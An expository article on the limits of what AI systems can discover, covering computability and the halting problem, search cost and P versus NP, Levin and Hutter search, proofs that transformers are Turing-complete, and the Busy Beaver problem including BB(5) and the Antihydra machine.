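# Limits on What AI Systems Can Discover: Computability, Search Cost, Data and Physical Experiment

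## Computability, and three other ways an answer can be out of reach

The theory of computability, which dates from the 1930s, studies which questions a mechanical procedure can answer. It sets one limit on what an AI system can discover. For example, no single algorithm can correctly determine, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Other limits have nothing to do with computability. An algorithm exists for finding the best opening move in chess, but it would not finish in any useful time. Nobody has the measurements needed to determine the mass of the axion, a particle that some physicists have proposed but nobody has observed. To learn whether a new drug prolongs life, someone has to give it to patients and wait.

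### Turing machines and the Church–Turing thesis

Mathematicians had long used an informal notion of a mechanical, or "effective", method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines it as a method that consists of finitely many exact instructions, gives the result after finitely many steps, can be followed by a person with paper and pencil, and requires no insight. In 1936 Alan Turing replaced this notion with an exact one. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine which rule applies, and that rule specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. A function *f* is computable if some Turing machine, started with any input *x* on its tape, halts after finitely many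 steps and leaves *f*(*x*) there.

The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function that a person could compute by an effective method. Alonzo Church independently defined the same class of functions in a very different way, and this agreement is part of why logicians trust the thesis. The thesis is not a theorem, because "effective method" is an informal notion. Emil Post called it a "working hypothesis".

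The Church-Turing thesis is about people calculating by rote. Later writers have stretched it to cover physics and the mind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some of these versions as "very distant relatives" of the original. This matters for the common argument that brains are physical and physical systems are computable, so a computer can do whatever a brain does. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), an essay which holds that human-level general intelligence in machines is impossible, rejects this argument on the ground that mathematics cannot adequately model the systems in question. The premise that physical systems are computable does need separate support, because Turing's analysis covers only pencil-and-paper calculation. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that some program matches a brain, not how to find that program or how long it would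 run.

If no Turing machine can do something, no AI system on an ordinary computer can do it either. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) points out that an AI system is a function implemented on a computer and is therefore computable. Its definition covers systems that draw random numbers as they run.

### Turing completeness and reach

Turing also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitates that machine. A system is Turing-complete if, given unlimited time and memory, it can run any program that any computer can run. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, call a collection of objects Turing-complete if, for every function that a Turing machine can compute, some object in the collection computes it. Each object must therefore accept inputs of any length.

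Whether language models meet this definition depends mostly on the software around the model. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, reads a fixed-length window and works with fixed-precision numbers. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single finite-precision transformer can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even if it writes out its intermediate steps. On long enough inputs, its encoding of word positions starts to repeat, and very small numbers round to zero. The paper also proves that an agent built from such transformers, with an external memory and simple tools, can simulate any Turing machine.

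Cui and colleagues find that what a system can compute depends on how its software handles text that outgrows the context window. If the software keeps replacing old text with a summary, the system has constant memory, so it cannot tell whether an arbitrarily long string is a palindrome. If the software slides the window and appends each new token at the end, the system matches a Turing machine whose memory grows in proportion to the input. If the software can run Python, the system is Turing-complete whatever the model is.

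So a very poor model can be part of a Turing-complete system. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) found a prompt under which Meta's Llama 4 correctly executed all 1,857 rules of a universal Lag system, an old type of computing machine. Untrained networks with random weights also succeeded once they exceeded a certain size, using a separately trained encoder and decoder to translate the symbols. Such a network would produce gibberish if asked about chemistry. The researchers conclude that training makes a model easier to program but does not add to the set of things it can compute. This does not contradict the negative result about single transformers, because here the text that serves as memory can grow without limit outside the context window.

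A universal system can also be slow. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) notes that earlier constructions for simulating Turing machines with transformers multiply the running time by a factor that depends on the simulated machine's memory, which makes them too slow for many problems.

A scientific result is within a system's reach if the system can obtain it with the time, computing power, data and instruments it has. Turing completeness assumes unlimited time and memory, and leaves out data and instruments. Cui and colleagues add that it also does not show whether a model can acquire the relevant program or use it reliably.

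### The halting problem

An infinite family of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. The standard example is the halting problem: does a given program *p* eventually stop when it runs on a given input *x*? Poonen's survey *Undecidable problems* (2012) sketches the proof. Suppose that a program *D* always stops and always answers this question correctly. A program is a piece of text, so it can serve as input to any program, including itself. We can therefore use *D* to build a program *H* that takes any program *q* as input, checks whether *q* halts on its own text, and then does the opposite. *H* loops forever if *D* answers "halts" and stops if *D* answers "does not halt". When *H* runs on its own text, *D*'s answer about that run is wrong whichever answer it gives, so no such *D* exists.

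For each candidate *D*, the proof uses *D* to build a program on which *D* fails, rather than producing a single program on which every method fails. Confirming that a program stops is easy in principle, since anyone can run it and report "yes" when it does, but no algorithm can confirm every case in which a program will never stop. Software can still settle the question for many ordinary programs. The T2 Temporal Prover, for example, has proved automatically that certain Windows device-driver routines always return.

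### Why no single question is undecidable

For any single yes-or-no question, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the correct answer. Poonen remarks that a single question cannot be undecidable in the algorithmic sense, since an algorithm that outputs the right answer exists "even if one might not know *which* algorithm it is".

This feels like a trick, and students tend to encounter it as one. A University of Illinois problem set includes an exercise from Michael Sipser's textbook about a set with a single member, which is 1 if someone will one day find life on Mars and 0 if nobody ever will. The set is decidable even if we don't know which number it contains, because a trivial program exists for each case and one of the two must be correct.

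The same reasoning covers any finite list of questions. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a physics paper, notes that ν yes-or-no questions have 2^ν possible sets of answers, that each set has a program that prints it, and that one set is entirely right. The reasoning also covers numbers, so if the axion exists, some very short program prints its mass to ten digits.

Computability alone therefore never rules out a specific finding. We may still lack a way to know which program is right, and most of the difficulty of science lies in finding that out. Undecidability can still affect a single question indirectly. Logicians also call a statement undecidable when a given set of axioms neither proves nor refutes it, as in Gödel's theorems. Poonen shows that, for any suitable axiom system, an undecidable family contains infinitely many questions that the system leaves open in this way. Otherwise,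 a program that lists every theorem would eventually settle each question in the family. Someone who works only from those axioms cannot prove the answer to such a question, though one of the two trivial programs still prints the right answer and stronger axioms might reveal which.

### Search cost

Halting is decidable for real computers because their memory is finite. A deterministic machine with a million bits of memory has at most 2^1,000,000 configurations, so it must either stop or return to an earlier configuration, after which it repeats forever. An observer could therefore decide whether it halts by waiting for it to stop or repeat, but this could take up to 2^1,000,000 steps, roughly a 1 followed by 300,000 zeros, which is far too many to run in practice.

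Exhaustive search is also impractical for much smaller problems. One example is deciding whether any assignment of values makes a logical formula true, when the formula joins *n* true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". A table of all the assignments would give the answer, but it has 2^*n* rows. For *n* = 100 that is about 1.3 × 10^30 rows, and a machine that checked 10^18 of them every second would need about 40,000 years. Checking a single proposed assignment is quick, because it only requires substituting the values into the formula. Search cost is the computation needed to find an answer among the candidates, as distinct from the computation needed to check one.

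Complexity theory makes the distinction precise. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps at most polynomial in the length *n* of the input, such as *n*² or *n*³. The class NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a certificate, like the assignment above, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, so that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and the problem of the logical formula is NP-hard. General methods for finding certificates exist, such as universal search, but none is known to run in polynomial time for every problem in NP.

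If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem. This is worst-case hardness, so typical instances may still be easy, and so may the instances that arise in nature or engineering.

Chess on the ordinary board falls outside this scheme because P and NP describe how computing time grows with the size of the input, and the ordinary board has only one size. In principle, a finite table of best moves could cover every position, but building it by working backwards from finished games would require a computer to go through roughly 10^44 legal positions. Nobody knows a short way to check a claimed best move either, since the checker has to consider the opponent's replies, the answers to those replies, and so on to the end of the game.

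The effort needed to check an answer matters a great deal for AI, because many current systems work by proposing candidates and testing them. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical treatment of AI-driven discovery, describes the usual loop, in which a model generates candidates, a verifier filters them, and the accepted ones go back into training. The verifier is whatever decides whether a candidate is right, such as a moment's computation for the logical formula or a clinical trial for the drug.

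### Data and physical action

Computation does not help when the available observations fit several answers equally well. Suppose an instrument reports only the sum of two unknown quantities, and the sum is 10. The quantities could be 3 and 7 or 4 and 6, and no analysis of that reading can determine which. An extra assumption could narrow the possibilities (perhaps theory requires the quantities to be equal), but the answer would then depend on that assumption, which may be false. The axion's mass is an example. Theory allows a wide range of values, and experiments have so far excluded only parts of that range.

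In the drug example, the data needed to answer the question do not exist until someone runs a trial. If the question is whether patients survive longer over five years, the trial takes at least five years, unless some earlier measurement reliably predicts survival. Better reasoning about which drugs to test could make some trials unnecessary, but it does not shorten the time needed to observe five-year survival in any one trial.

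People sometimes attribute this kind of delay to AI systems' lack of bodies. The word "embodiment" covers two claims that require different kinds of evidence. One is that a discovery requires someone to act on the world to get evidence, such as by mixing reagents, pointing a telescope or dosing a patient. The system that has the idea need not do this itself, because a technician, a contract laboratory or a robot can carry out the experiment and send back the results.

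The other claim is that some concepts or skills form only through bodily experience. If that is right, a system without a body might misunderstand measurements however many it received, and hiring people to carry out its experiments would not fix this. The claim has some everyday support for skills, since laboratories sometimes fail to reproduce a technique from the published description until one of their members has watched it done. It is far more contested for concepts. The length of a drug trial shows that somebody must act and wait, but not whether a system trained on text can understand what an illness is.

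### The Existential Theory of Research

In *The Existential Theory of Research*, Majumdar (2026) mathematically classifies the obstacles to discovery as problems of representation, observation and computation. The goal is to discover a list *x* of *d* numbers. A representation Ψ is a set of *N* building blocks, and *x* is simple in Ψ if a few blocks, say *k*, are enough to build it. An observation operator Φ takes *m* measurements of *x*, with *m* much smaller than *d*, and yields data *y* = Φ*x* plus noise. An inference procedure then estimates *x* from *y*.

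Each heading comes with a known barrier. For representation, let K₁ and K₂ be the numbers of blocks that *x* needs in two different orthonormal sets, and let μ be the largest overlap between a block from one set and a block from the other. Then

K₁(*x*) · K₂(*x*) ≥ 1/μ².

A signal of 10,000 points can be described either point by point or as a sum of waves. A single spike needs only one block in the point-by-point description, but since 1/μ² is 10,000 here, it needs all 10,000 waves in the other. Observing enough to recover every signal made of *k* blocks takes on the order of *k* log(*N*/*k*) measurements with the usual random schemes. For *k* = 10 and *N* = 10,000, that is about 70, up to a constant factor. Computing the explanation with the fewest blocks is NP-hard.

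Majumdar concludes that no method can guarantee simple descriptions in incompatible representations, recovery from too few measurements, and fast exact inference all at once, and calls this a three-way trade-off. The proof rules out each guarantee separately (fast inference only on the assumption that P ≠ NP), so giving up two would not make the third possible, and the result is not really a trade-off. The barriers concern guarantees over all cases. In what the paper calls the stable regime, there are enough measurements and an efficient method recovers the answer. This is ordinary compressed sensing, which engineers use routinely.

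The taxonomy is most useful on two points. It gives the data constraint an exact form: if two different *k*-block explanations produce identical data, no algorithm can restore uniqueness, and only a change in the measurements or the representation will help. And it adds an obstacle that search cost, data and physical action do not cover, namely having the wrong concepts. A phenomenon that needs *k* blocks in the right representation will, in almost any wrong one, appear to need all *d*. (The paper's formula for the resulting number of measurements, *k* log(*d*/*k*) with *d* put in place of *k*, comes out as zero in exactly this case. About *d* measurements is the sensible reading.)

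Undecidability does not arise in the scheme, because a search through all combinations of finitely many blocks always ends. The scheme also leaves out embodiment, in both senses, because *m* counts measurements regardless of the time, money or physical action each one takes. One pixel of a photograph and one patient followed for five years each add 1 to *m*.

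## Universal search: a program that finds any checkable answer but takes too long

If a computer can check answers to a question, a known program will eventually find a correct answer if there is one. The program needs no knowledge of the subject. The mathematician Leonid Levin published the idea in 1973, and computer scientists now call it universal search or Levin search. Other methods can be faster only by a constant factor, which does not grow with the size of the problem but is usually enormous.

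### How Levin search works

Suppose the task is to find, for a given input *x*, some *y* that passes a quick test. For example, *x* could be a 600-digit number and *y* a pair of smaller numbers whose product is *x*, so that the test is a multiplication. The obvious method is to try every possible *y*. Levin search goes through every possible program instead:

1. Write all programs in binary, using a code in which no program is the beginning of a longer one.
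2. Run them all in parallel, giving a program of ℓ bits a share 2^−ℓ of the computing time, so that each extra bit halves the share. The code in step 1 ensures that the shares add up to at most 1.
3. Whenever a program prints something, test it.
4. Stop at the first output that passes.

A machine with one processor can do this by switching between programs. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a simple variant in which program 1 runs on every second step, program 2 on every second step that remains, and so on, so the order is 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Some programs never stop, and because of the halting problem no algorithm can filter them all out beforehand. They don't block the other programs, because each uses only its own share of the steps.

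Now suppose that some program *p*, ℓ(*p*) bits long, finds an answer for *x* in time *t*, including the time for the test. Since *p* receives a share 2^−ℓ(*p*) of the computing time, Levin search finishes after at most about

2^ℓ(*p*) · *t*

steps. This holds for every *p* at once, including programs that nobody has written yet. If a fast factoring method exists and fits into 2,000 bits, Levin search already factors large numbers as fast as that method, up to a factor of 2^2000. The factor stays the same however long the numbers get.

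If P = NP, then Levin search already finds a certificate in polynomial time whenever one exists, and mathematicians have had the algorithm since 1973 without being able to prove that it runs in polynomial time.

Levin's *Universal Sequential Search Problems* states the result in one sentence, without proof. Most of that short paper concerns what we now call NP-completeness. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, based on a 2021 talk, Levin recalls that Andrei Kolmogorov found this kind of optimality too abstract but agreed to let him include it.

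In the same talk, Levin describes the search by assigning each answer a complexity, which is the smallest sum of program length and the base-2 logarithm of running time among all programs that produce the answer. A 60-bit program that runs for 2^20 steps gives a sum of 80, as does a 40-bit program that runs for 2^40 steps. The search finds every answer with complexity up to *k* in about 2^*k* steps. Unlike P and NP, this measure applies to a single problem, so one can ask how hard it is to find a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof's length does not determine this difficulty, because a short proof can be harder to find than a long one.

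### Hutter's extension to problems without a quick test

Levin search is only useful if the test is quick. Multiplying two large matrices is a problem where it is not, since the ordinary way to check a product is to compute it again. Hutter's algorithm avoids the test by looking for programs that are provably correct. It needs a formal specification of the problem, and it divides its time among three jobs:

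- 10% goes to listing all proofs in a formal system and picking out those which establish that some program *p* always meets the specification within some time bound *t_p*.
- 10% goes to calculating these time bounds for the input at hand.
- 80% goes to running whichever program has the lowest bound so far.

The total time is at most

5 · *t_p*(*x*) + *d_p* · (time to calculate *t_p*(*x*)) + *c_p*

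for every provably correct program *p*. The schoolbook method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ steps, and mathematicians know methods that need fewer for large *n*. If there is an undiscovered method that provably needs only about *n*² log *n* steps, Hutter's algorithm already matches it on large enough matrices, to within a factor of about 5.

The exponential factor is now in the constants, since *c_p* contains 2^ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, *c_p* exceeds 10^300 steps. Hutter concedes that his bounds on the constants are "tremendous". He also notes that the theorem does not help with poorly specified problems, which include most of empirical science. For example, nobody can write a formal specification of "a drug that slows Alzheimer's disease" from which a proof could start.

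### How far the computing power goes

The factor 2^ℓ makes it easy to estimate how long the programs in a blind search can be for a given amount of computation. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a language model from the company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or about 2^89, the largest published estimate as of September 2025. There are 2^88 strings of 11 bytes, so a blind search with the same amount of computation could run each program of that length for one or two operations. A thousand times more computation would increase the program length by about ten bits, little more than one byte.

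Physics limits such budgets. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with energy *E* can pass through at most 2*E*/(πħ) distinguishable states per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For one kilogram of matter, with *E* = *mc*², the limit is about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. In *Computational Capacity of the Universe* (2002), the physicist Seth Lloyd applied the limit to the observable universe and calculated that it could have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang.

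| Budget | Operations | Power of 2 | Program length at one operation each | Program length at a billion operations each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 training run | 5 × 10^26 | 2^89 | 11 bytes | 7 bytes |
| One kilogram of matter for a year, at the physical limit | 2 × 10^58 | 2^193 | 24 bytes | 20 bytes |
| Observable universe to date | 10^120 | 2^399 | 50 bytes | 46 bytes |

Fifty bytes is one short line of code.

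The comparison is very crude. A floating-point operation on a chip, a step of a program and one of Lloyd's changes of state are three different things. The program lengths also depend on the programming language. If a language has a one-byte instruction for "solve this system of equations", an 11-byte program can do a great deal. Switching languages lengthens any program by at most a constant, the size of a translator between the two languages, but a translator can easily be longer than all the programs in the table.

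More importantly, nobody trains a language model by trying programs one after another. Gradient descent, the usual training method, measures the model's error and adjusts all of its weights at once in the direction that reduces the error. Training can produce very long programs this way, such as the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights take up about 810 billion bytes. So the table rules out blind search for programs longer than a few bytes, but it doesn't limit guided searches.

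### Learning as a way to shorten the search

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, use Levin's bound to measure how much such guidance can speed up the search. For a task with a checker, any answer a solver can find with learning, it could also find eventually by enumeration, but learning can reduce the factor 2^ℓ. Ray Solomonoff had observed that an experienced solver can describe a new program briefly by referring to parts it already knows. Achille and Soatto make this exact by proving that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that the training data share with the solution. Fifty shared bits can therefore make the search about 10^15 times faster.

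The theorem describes the best use any solver could make of the data, so it does not measure how much a given model has extracted. Achille and Soatto also warn that accuracy alone can mislead, because a system with enough computing power and no penalty for time can get every answer right by brute force without learning anything it could use elsewhere. They would rather measure success per unit of computation.

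No one knows how large the constants must be, but Levin suspects that they could be modest. Human brains evolved for jumping around in trees and yet can prove theorems, so he thinks, though he admits this is just a feeling, that brains must contain some efficient and fairly universal method of guessing. He asks whether a complete search problem (one to which all other search problems reduce) has a "perfect" algorithm, one that no other algorithm could run ten times faster than, even on some infinite subset of cases.

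### Proofs that transformers are universal

A transformer that writes out its intermediate steps and reads them back (chain of thought) can use that text as a Turing machine uses its tape. Several proofs show that this is enough to imitate any Turing machine, but they make different assumptions.

Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinković gave an early proof that transformers are Turing complete in *Attention is Turing Complete* (2021). William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) that a model can solve every problem in P if it may write a number of tokens polynomial in the length of the input. Both proofs use "hard" attention, in which the model uses only the positions with the highest scores. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every position at least a little weight. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues proved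 Turing completeness for softmax attention in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025). Brösamle and Eckstein also use softmax in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), and they include the rounding in real hardware.

The table lists what each construction needs to imitate a Turing machine that runs for *t* steps and uses *s* tape cells.

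| Proof | Precision of the numbers | Tokens written | Text the model must be able to see | Size of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Unlimited | Proportional to *t* | Everything so far | Fixed |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Grows as log *t* | Proportional to *t* | Everything so far | Fixed |
| Jiang and colleagues | Grows in proportion to *t* | Exponential in *t* | Everything so far | Fixed |
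| Brösamle and Eckstein, plain | Grows as log log *t* | Proportional to *t* | Everything so far | Depth and width grow as log *t* |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | Grows as log log *s* | Proportional to *t* | Proportional to *s* | Depth and width grow as log *s* |

In every row, something has to grow without limit. The exponential entry is the worst, because imitating even a few hundred steps could take more tokens than anyone will ever generate. The last two rows are closest to practice. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens. But their network must grow with the length of the computation, so the result covers a family of transformers rather than a single one.

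Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, tested an existing model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They translated a small universal Turing machine into a Lag system with 2,027 rules. Such a system reads the symbols at the front of a string, adds the result to the back and deletes the front symbol. They tested every rule, and the model applied each one correctly under a single prompt. For the system to be universal, the model must always choose its most probable output, and the string must be free to grow outside the context window. The model must also sometimes emit two symbols at a time, because otherwise the string could never get longer and the system would have no more memory than its input takes up.

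### Why these proofs do not tell us what training finds

A person chooses the weights in the mathematical constructions and writes the rules into the prompt in the Gemini experiment. The proofs therefore show that suitable weights or prompts exist, but not whether training would ever produce them.

A learning method can fail to find a solution that exists, and the parity problem is the standard example. Each 100-bit string is labeled 1 if it has an odd number of 1s in a fixed, secret subset of positions, and 0 otherwise. A short program can recover the subset from a little over 100 random examples, since each example is a linear equation modulo 2. Gradient descent generally fails when the subset is large. It has no slope to follow, because even a guess that is right about 99 of the 100 positions predicts the labels of random strings no better than a coin toss.

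Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry discuss this example in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, an informal exchange about why neural networks generalise. Dmitry argues that a network only finds solutions it can reach through a series of small changes from where it started, even if a better program is very short. He adds that a network which had already learned some language and logic could solve parity indirectly.

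Brösamle and Eckstein make the same distinction about their own theorem, and they ran experiments to see how much it predicts. They trained small transformers to imitate a standard solver on hard Sudoku puzzles. A six-layer model that wrote periodic summaries learned the method well. Without summaries, a model of the same size did badly on long solutions, even when its training included solutions of up to about 16,000 tokens. Adding two layers fixed this, as their theorem suggests. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. A larger model with summaries, trained only on puzzles with solutions of up to about 4,000 tokens, solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, each of which took between 1 million and 9 million tokens.

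So training can install a general algorithm, which the model can then run far beyond the lengths it trained on. But the researchers wrote the solver themselves, recorded its steps and trained the model to copy them. The experiment did not test whether a model can find an algorithm that nobody has.

Qiao and colleagues assume unlimited precision and a training process that draws the weights from a continuous distribution. They prove that, under these conditions, training has zero probability of producing a transformer that evaluates arithmetic expressions of every length by a fixed step-by-step rule. This is because a single digit can change the answer to an arithmetic expression, but each token has less influence on the transformer's output as the text gets longer. In a text of *n* tokens, changing one earlier token shifts the final output of a network with *L* layers by at most a constant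 times (ln *n*)^(*L*−1)/*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

The "probability zero" result concerns perfect accuracy at every length, a standard no physical computer meets either. The paper's experiments are more informative about practice. On 1,300 expressions with up to 30 operators, the model GLM-4.5-Air got 73% right in one pass and 83% when a simple loop had it choose and carry out one operation at a time. At 30 operators, the loop was ahead by 35 percentage points. On short expressions, the loop sometimes did no better or did worse, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

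### Deutsch's case that universality matters

The physicist David Deutsch gives universality much more weight. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can understand. He starts from the premise that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including the thinking of a cleverer being. If we couldn't grasp that being's explanation because we lacked speed or memory, we could make up for it with writing, computers and patience. Any other obstacle would close part of the world to us however much computation we had, and Deutsch regards believing in such an obstacle as tantamount to believing in the supernatural. He concludes that no class of explanations is closed to a universal explainer, human or artificial.

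One can object that carrying out the steps of a computation is not the same as understanding it. A clerk could work through a symbolic proof without knowing what it was about. A defender of Deutsch would have to reply that understanding is also a computation, which the clerk's brain could run. That is plausible if one accepts Deutsch's assumption about physics.

Even if we grant the whole argument, it shows only that no discovery is out of reach in principle, not how long any particular discovery would take. Levin search can also find any checkable answer in principle, yet with the whole universe as its computer it would not get past one-line programs. Deutsch recognises this gap between what is possible and what we can do now. In "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he argues that the laws of physics make artificial general intelligence possible, and that we lack it because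 nobody understands creativity well enough to program it. On his account, an ordinary laptop is already a universal computer but will not be a universal explainer until it has the right program. His argument is effective against the claim that machines, as machines, can never reach certain truths.

### Is learning human-like intelligence intractable?

Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that machine learning cannot feasibly produce a program with human-like intelligence. They imagine generous conditions in which an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, can draw examples of situations paired with human behaviour. She wants a learning method that runs in polynomial time and outputs a program no longer than a given length. The standard is deliberately low, since the program only has to behave in a human-like way noticeably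 more often than chance.

The proof shows that such a method would also solve a problem about random bit strings labelled 0 or 1. The problem is to decide whether some short program predicts every label or no short program does appreciably better than guessing, given that one of the two is true. Dr. Ingenia could solve it easily by treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour, running the method, and testing the resulting program on fresh examples. If that program beats chance, a short program for the labels exists. But Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this decision problem is NP-hard (under reductions that may use randomness), so an efficient method would yield efficient randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithms exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the near future will be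 at best "decoys".

Michael Guerzhoy, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), replies that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the distribution of the examples. Hirahara's theorem establishes worst-case hardness. It concerns methods that must work for every distribution, including ones designed to encode hard puzzles, and it leaves open how hard typical cases are. Human behaviour follows a particular distribution, and the proof does not show that it is one of the hard ones. If the reasoning worked for human behaviour, it would also work for handwritten digits, with images as the situations and digits as the behaviour. No efficient method could then learn to read them, yet banks were using neural networks to read cheques in the 1990s.

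Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. It would need a definition of "human-like" precise enough to determine which distributions count. It would also have to account for the biases of actual learning systems, which do better on some kinds of data than on others. His reply does not show that learning human-like behaviour is tractable. It may well be hard, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

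## Busy Beaver numbers: a question no single algorithm can answer in full

In 1962, the mathematician Tibor Radó invented the busy beaver game, a competition for Turing machines. For a given number *n*, the competitors are all the Turing machines that have *n* states and use only the symbols 0 and 1. Each machine starts on a blank tape (all 0s). Some of the machines run forever. The Busy Beaver number BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine that eventually halts.

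The obvious way to find BB(*n*), described in Quanta Magazine (2025), is to list all the machines, simulate each one, discard those that show signs of never halting, such as an endless loop, and record the longest run among the rest. The list is finite because a machine has 2*n* rules and each rule has 2 · 2 · (*n* + 1) possible versions, counting "halt" as an extra state. That makes (4(*n* + 1))^(2*n*) machines, or about 6 × 10^13 for *n* = 5. The method can fail because a machine can run forever without showing any sign that we recognise.

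### Why no program computes BB(n)

If a program could compute BB(*n*) for every *n*, we could use it to decide whether any program *p* halts on any input *x*. We would build a Turing machine that writes *x* on the blank tape and then runs *p*, compute BB(*k*), where *k* is the machine's number of states, and run the machine for that many steps. If it had not halted by then, it never would. But no algorithm solves the halting problem, so no program computes BB(*n*) for every *n*.

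The argument also works with any number larger than BB(*n*), so no computable function is larger than BB(*n*) for every *n*. In fact, for any computable function *f*, BB(*n*) exceeds *f*(*n*) once *n* is large enough.

Each Busy Beaver number is a whole number, so some program prints it. A program can also approach BB(*n*) from below by running all the *n*-state machines in parallel and displaying the length of the longest completed run so far. The display reaches BB(*n*) after a finite time and then never changes, but no algorithm can determine, for every *n*, when the display has reached BB(*n*).

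### How the bbchallenge collaboration found BB(5)

The first four Busy Beaver numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In September 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody could rule out another five-state machine that halts after more steps. According to Spektrum's *Fleißige Biber*, many experts long suspected that BB(5) might be out of reach.

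bbchallenge, an online collaboration in which several members go only by usernames, settled the question in 2024. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, present the proof that BB(5) = 47,176,870. It goes through 181,385,789 machines and establishes for each one whether it halts. This is far fewer than 6 × 10^13 because the enumeration fills in a machine's rules only when the run needs them, so machines that differ only in rules they never use count as one.

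Simulation is enough to identify the machines that halt. The collaboration wrote "deciders" for the others, programs that each search for one type of proof that a machine runs forever. The simplest search for a configuration that repeats, perhaps shifted along the tape. Another searches for a simple description that fits the starting tape, still fits after any further step, and fits no configuration in which the machine halts. A machine with such a description never halts. No decider worked on about a dozen machines, so members wrote a separate proof for each. They then wrote the whole argument in Coq, a proof assistant, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The community has since repeated the check in another proof assistant, Lean. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly digest, reports that Marcelo Fornet used the language model Claude to translate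 all but two of the machines' proofs in July 2026, and that the last two followed within days.

No fixed set of deciders can work for every *n*, because it would amount to a program that computes BB. The difficulties are already severe at *n* = 6. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a contributor called mxdys found a six-state machine in June 2025 that halts after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10 steps. The expression 10↑↑*k* means a tower of *k* tens, each the exponent of the one below. Here, the value of a tower of about eight tens gives the height of a second tower, and the value of the second gives the height of a third, which is the bound on the number of steps. Nobody can run this machine to the end, so in practice even a "yes" to the halting question can require a proof. People know that this machine halts only because they worked out mathematical rules that skip over enormous numbers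 of steps.

### Antihydra

Antihydra is another six-state machine. In June 2024, mxdys noticed that its behaviour looked random, and a contributor called Racheline soon found the rules behind it. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* states and proves these rules.

Write A(*a*, *b*) for a tape that contains *a* ones, then a single 0, then *b* ones, with 0s everywhere else, and with the head just past the last 1 in the state called E. From there, the machine does one of three things:

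- If *b* is even, it reaches A(*a* + 2, 3*b*/2 + 2).
- If *b* is odd and *a* is greater than 0, it reaches A(*a* − 1, (3*b* + 3)/2).
- If *b* is odd and *a* is 0, it halts.

The factor 3/2 arises because the head sweeps back and forth, and each sweep takes two 1s from one side of the head and puts three on the other. What happens at the end depends on whether a single 1 is left over, and therefore on whether *b* was odd.

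From a blank tape, Antihydra reaches A(0, 4) after 11 steps. The run then continues as follows.

| From | *b* is | To | Turing machine steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A(0, 4) | even | A(2, 8) | 47 |
| A(2, 8) | even | A(4, 14) | 111 |
| A(4, 14) | even | A(6, 23) | 250 |
| A(6, 23) | odd | A(5, 36) | 500 |
| A(5, 36) | even | A(7, 56) | 1,209 |
| A(7, 56) | even | A(9, 86) | 2,713 |

The number *a* therefore goes up by 2 when *b* is even and down by 1 when *b* is odd, and the machine halts if *a* would fall below 0. We can now ignore the tape and start with *b* = 4, repeatedly replacing *b* by 3*b*/2 + 2, rounded down. Antihydra halts if and only if, at some point, the odd values so far outnumber the even values by more than two to one.

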